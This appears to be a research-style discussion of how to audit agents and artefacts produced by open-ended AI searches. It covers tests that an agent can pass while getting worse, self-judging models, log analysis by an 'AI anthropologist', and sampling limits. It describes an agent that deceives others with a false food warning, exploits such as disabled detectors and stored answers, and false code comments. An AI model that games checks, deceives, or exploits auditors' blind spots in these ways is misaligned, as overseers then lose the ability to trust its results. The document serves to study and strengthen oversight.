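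Held-out tasks must also have different limits from the tasks used in the search. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent can improve on a time-limited test at every update while getting steadily worse. In a version of their example with six tasks, the first agent can solve all of them, but none within the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and unable to solve another.

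| Updates so far | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

An automatic check that accepts every higher score would approve all three updates. A new set of tasks with the same time limit might not reveal the loss, but an occasional test with a longer limit would. Moser and colleagues recommend such tests.

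They also prove a broader limit, that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, some program can run the check on itself, then behave badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Hiding the check makes such a program harder to write, but one still exists. The proof concerns the worst case over all possible programs, so it doesn't mean that practical checks usually fail. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a program can test everything and make no mistakes about the limited score, although the previous example shows that this score can mislead. The theorem doesn't cover human reviewers, but they wouldn't necessarily do better.

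### Searching for failures

Held-out tasks cover only what somebody thought to test. Lu and colleagues try to widen that range with Automated Capability Discovery, which is itself an open-ended search. One foundation model, the "scientist", receives a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as Python code with instructions and a scoring method. It adjusts the difficulty based on how well the model being tested, the "subject", performs, and discards proposals that are not interestingly new compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. The subject then attempts each task several times. The scientist and the subject can be the same model.

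With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents each. Some failures were surprisingly basic. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did not make the replacement, though it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. GPT-4o is an old model, so the individual failures matter less now than the method for finding them.

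People who reviewed the tasks considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed with the automatic judge's at an F1 score of 0.86. This score combines the share of the judge's passes that people considered correct with the share of correct answers, according to people, that the judge passed. A high score is less impressive if most answers are correct. If people accepted three quarters of the answers, a judge that passed everything would also score 0.86. Lu and colleagues' judge was not that lenient, but it passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, and it agreed with people less on very difficult tasks. Both weaknesses are a problem in an audit because they hide failures, especially on the tasks that people also find hardest to check.

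### Reading agents and their histories

Interpretability methods examine how a system works inside, so they may reveal faults that no test has triggered. Ecoffet and colleagues worry that open-ended search could invent kinds of neural network that existing methods don't fit, and that understanding each one would take people enormous effort. They therefore call for automatic interpretability and suggest starting with agents from current searches.

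The problem has so far been less severe for agent designs, because people can read the code that the search writes, and an analysis of the unchanged model applies to every agent that uses it. But Kumar and colleagues warn that the language model's comments in their evolved warriors may be false, so an auditor can't rely on the comments to explain what a program does.

A simple statistical model was used to predict how many human-written opponents a warrior would beat or tie with, given only an embedding of its code. It explained 46% of the variance on warriors it had not seen. That makes it useful for deciding which warriors to test first, but it is not accurate enough to replace the battles.

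When a search produces agents that live and interact for thousands of steps, their histories are too long for people to read. *TerraLingua* uses an "AI anthropologist", a set of prompts that have Claude models analyse the logs after a run has ended. A model first labels events and habits, such as theft, trade or deception, and must support each label with an exact quotation. A second prompt then has a model check the labels against the log and confirm, correct or reject them. The researchers developed the list of labels from early runs and then kept it unchanged, but it includes a label for unexpected behaviour.

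This method found patterns that would have been hard to notice by reading a few logs. They included groups of agents that built up shared guides and referred to one another's notes, rather like academics citing papers. Counts from the logs support this finding. On average, about 41% of the agents in a note's own community read it, compared with 6% of agents outside. The paper also describes an agent that left a false warning about scarce food in the south. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead others and have a clear path to the food. An auditor could recognise the deception because the log contained this reasoning as well as the note, which alone could have been an honest mistake.

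The anthropologist never influences the world it studies, so the agents can't adapt to its judgements. This is an advantage over the scorers in most open-ended searches. If designers began to remove agents that it labelled deceptive, agents that deceived in ways it missed would survive. *TerraLingua* reports that the researchers compared the anthropologist's analyses with human assessments but gives no figures for the agreement, so its error rate is unknown.

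### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a search has filled an archive with 2,000 artefacts, as each run of the rebuilt Picbreeder did, and an auditor examines 100 of them at random without finding a fault. If 3% of the archive were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound artefacts would be about

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048, or just under 5%.

If an auditor examines a random sample of 100 artefacts from 2,000 and finds no faults, they can rule out fault rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but up to 60 faulty artefacts could remain. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number examined. With 300 clean artefacts it is about 1%, or 20 artefacts. If only one artefact were faulty, the auditor would have to examine 1,900 of the 2,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

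Random samples are good for finding common faults. If 10% of the pictures in an archive are meaningless grey patterns, a sample of 30 will include at least one about 96% of the time. But random samples often miss rare exploits, which may be the most important artefacts in the archive because they score so highly. Node 114 was one agent from a run of 150 iterations. If every iteration had added an agent to the archive, a random sample of ten would have had about a 7% chance of including it, whereas an auditor who opened the top-scoring agent would have found it at once. An audit should examine both a random sample and the top-scoring artefacts. It should also examine artefacts with unusually many descendants, because a fault in one of these can spread.

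The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only 80%, the limit rises from about 60 artefacts to about 75. The result also applies only to the archive as it stood when the auditor drew the sample. If the search continues, later artefacts need their own sample. This is a good practical reason for safety judgements to expire, as they do under Sheth and colleagues' definition.

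### When one model does every job

An auditor may also miss the same faults as the scorer. In a hypothetical search, 100 of 1,000 artefacts are faulty. The scorer catches 90 of these, and the search discards them. The ten faulty artefacts left in the archive are the ones the scorer could not recognise, so they are harder to find than their number suggests. Three auditors then examine everything that is left.

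| Auditor | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as the scorer | About 0 | About 10 |
| An equally accurate model with unrelated errors | 9 | 1 |
| A person who notices only half of all faults | 5 | 5 |

The person is the least accurate of the three but far more useful than a second look by the scorer. Real models fall somewhere between the first two rows. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee unrelated errors, as the close agreement between Gangloff's two judges suggests.

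A shared blind spot can also affect which artefacts exist to be audited, because no scorer or auditor will see a kind of task that the model never proposes. Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs with different seeds produced similar collections of tasks, and they suggest that a collection can serve as a stable signature of a model's abilities. However, the collections would also be similar if GPT-4o missed the same areas in every run. About 20% of its proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not stalled, but GPT-4o itself judged which ones were new. The human survey covered only tasks that GPT-4o had written, so it could not show which were missing.

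One task that the paper presents as a surprising success in spatial reasoning shows the danger of letting a model mark answers to its own questions. The task describes an object by its outlines. From the front, it is a square with sides of four units, topped by a triangle three units high, for a total height of seven. From the side, it is five units high, including the triangle. On a plain reading, no object fits both views. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid three units high with a total height of five, and did not mention the contradiction. GPT-4o had also written the task, and its confused answer still counted as a success. This is a single example, and people found most of the tasks valid. But a model that misses a contradiction when it writes a question is likely to miss it again when it marks the answer.

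*TerraLingua* separates the roles better. Its agents run on a DeepSeek model and its anthropologist on Claude models, so different models generate the behaviour and interpret it. However, Claude models both assign the anthropologist's labels and check them. The checking prompt can catch careless errors, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the log, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken idea of what counts as cooperation.

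Designers can measure part of this problem by planting artefacts with known faults in the archive and counting how many the scorer misses, how many the auditor misses, and how many both miss. In the table's example, an auditor with unrelated errors would miss about one in ten of the faults that got past the scorer, while a copy of the scorer would miss nearly all of them. Planted faults should include exploits from earlier searches, such as disabled detectors and stored answers, since these have already got past a real check. The counts can't be used to estimate miss rates for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.
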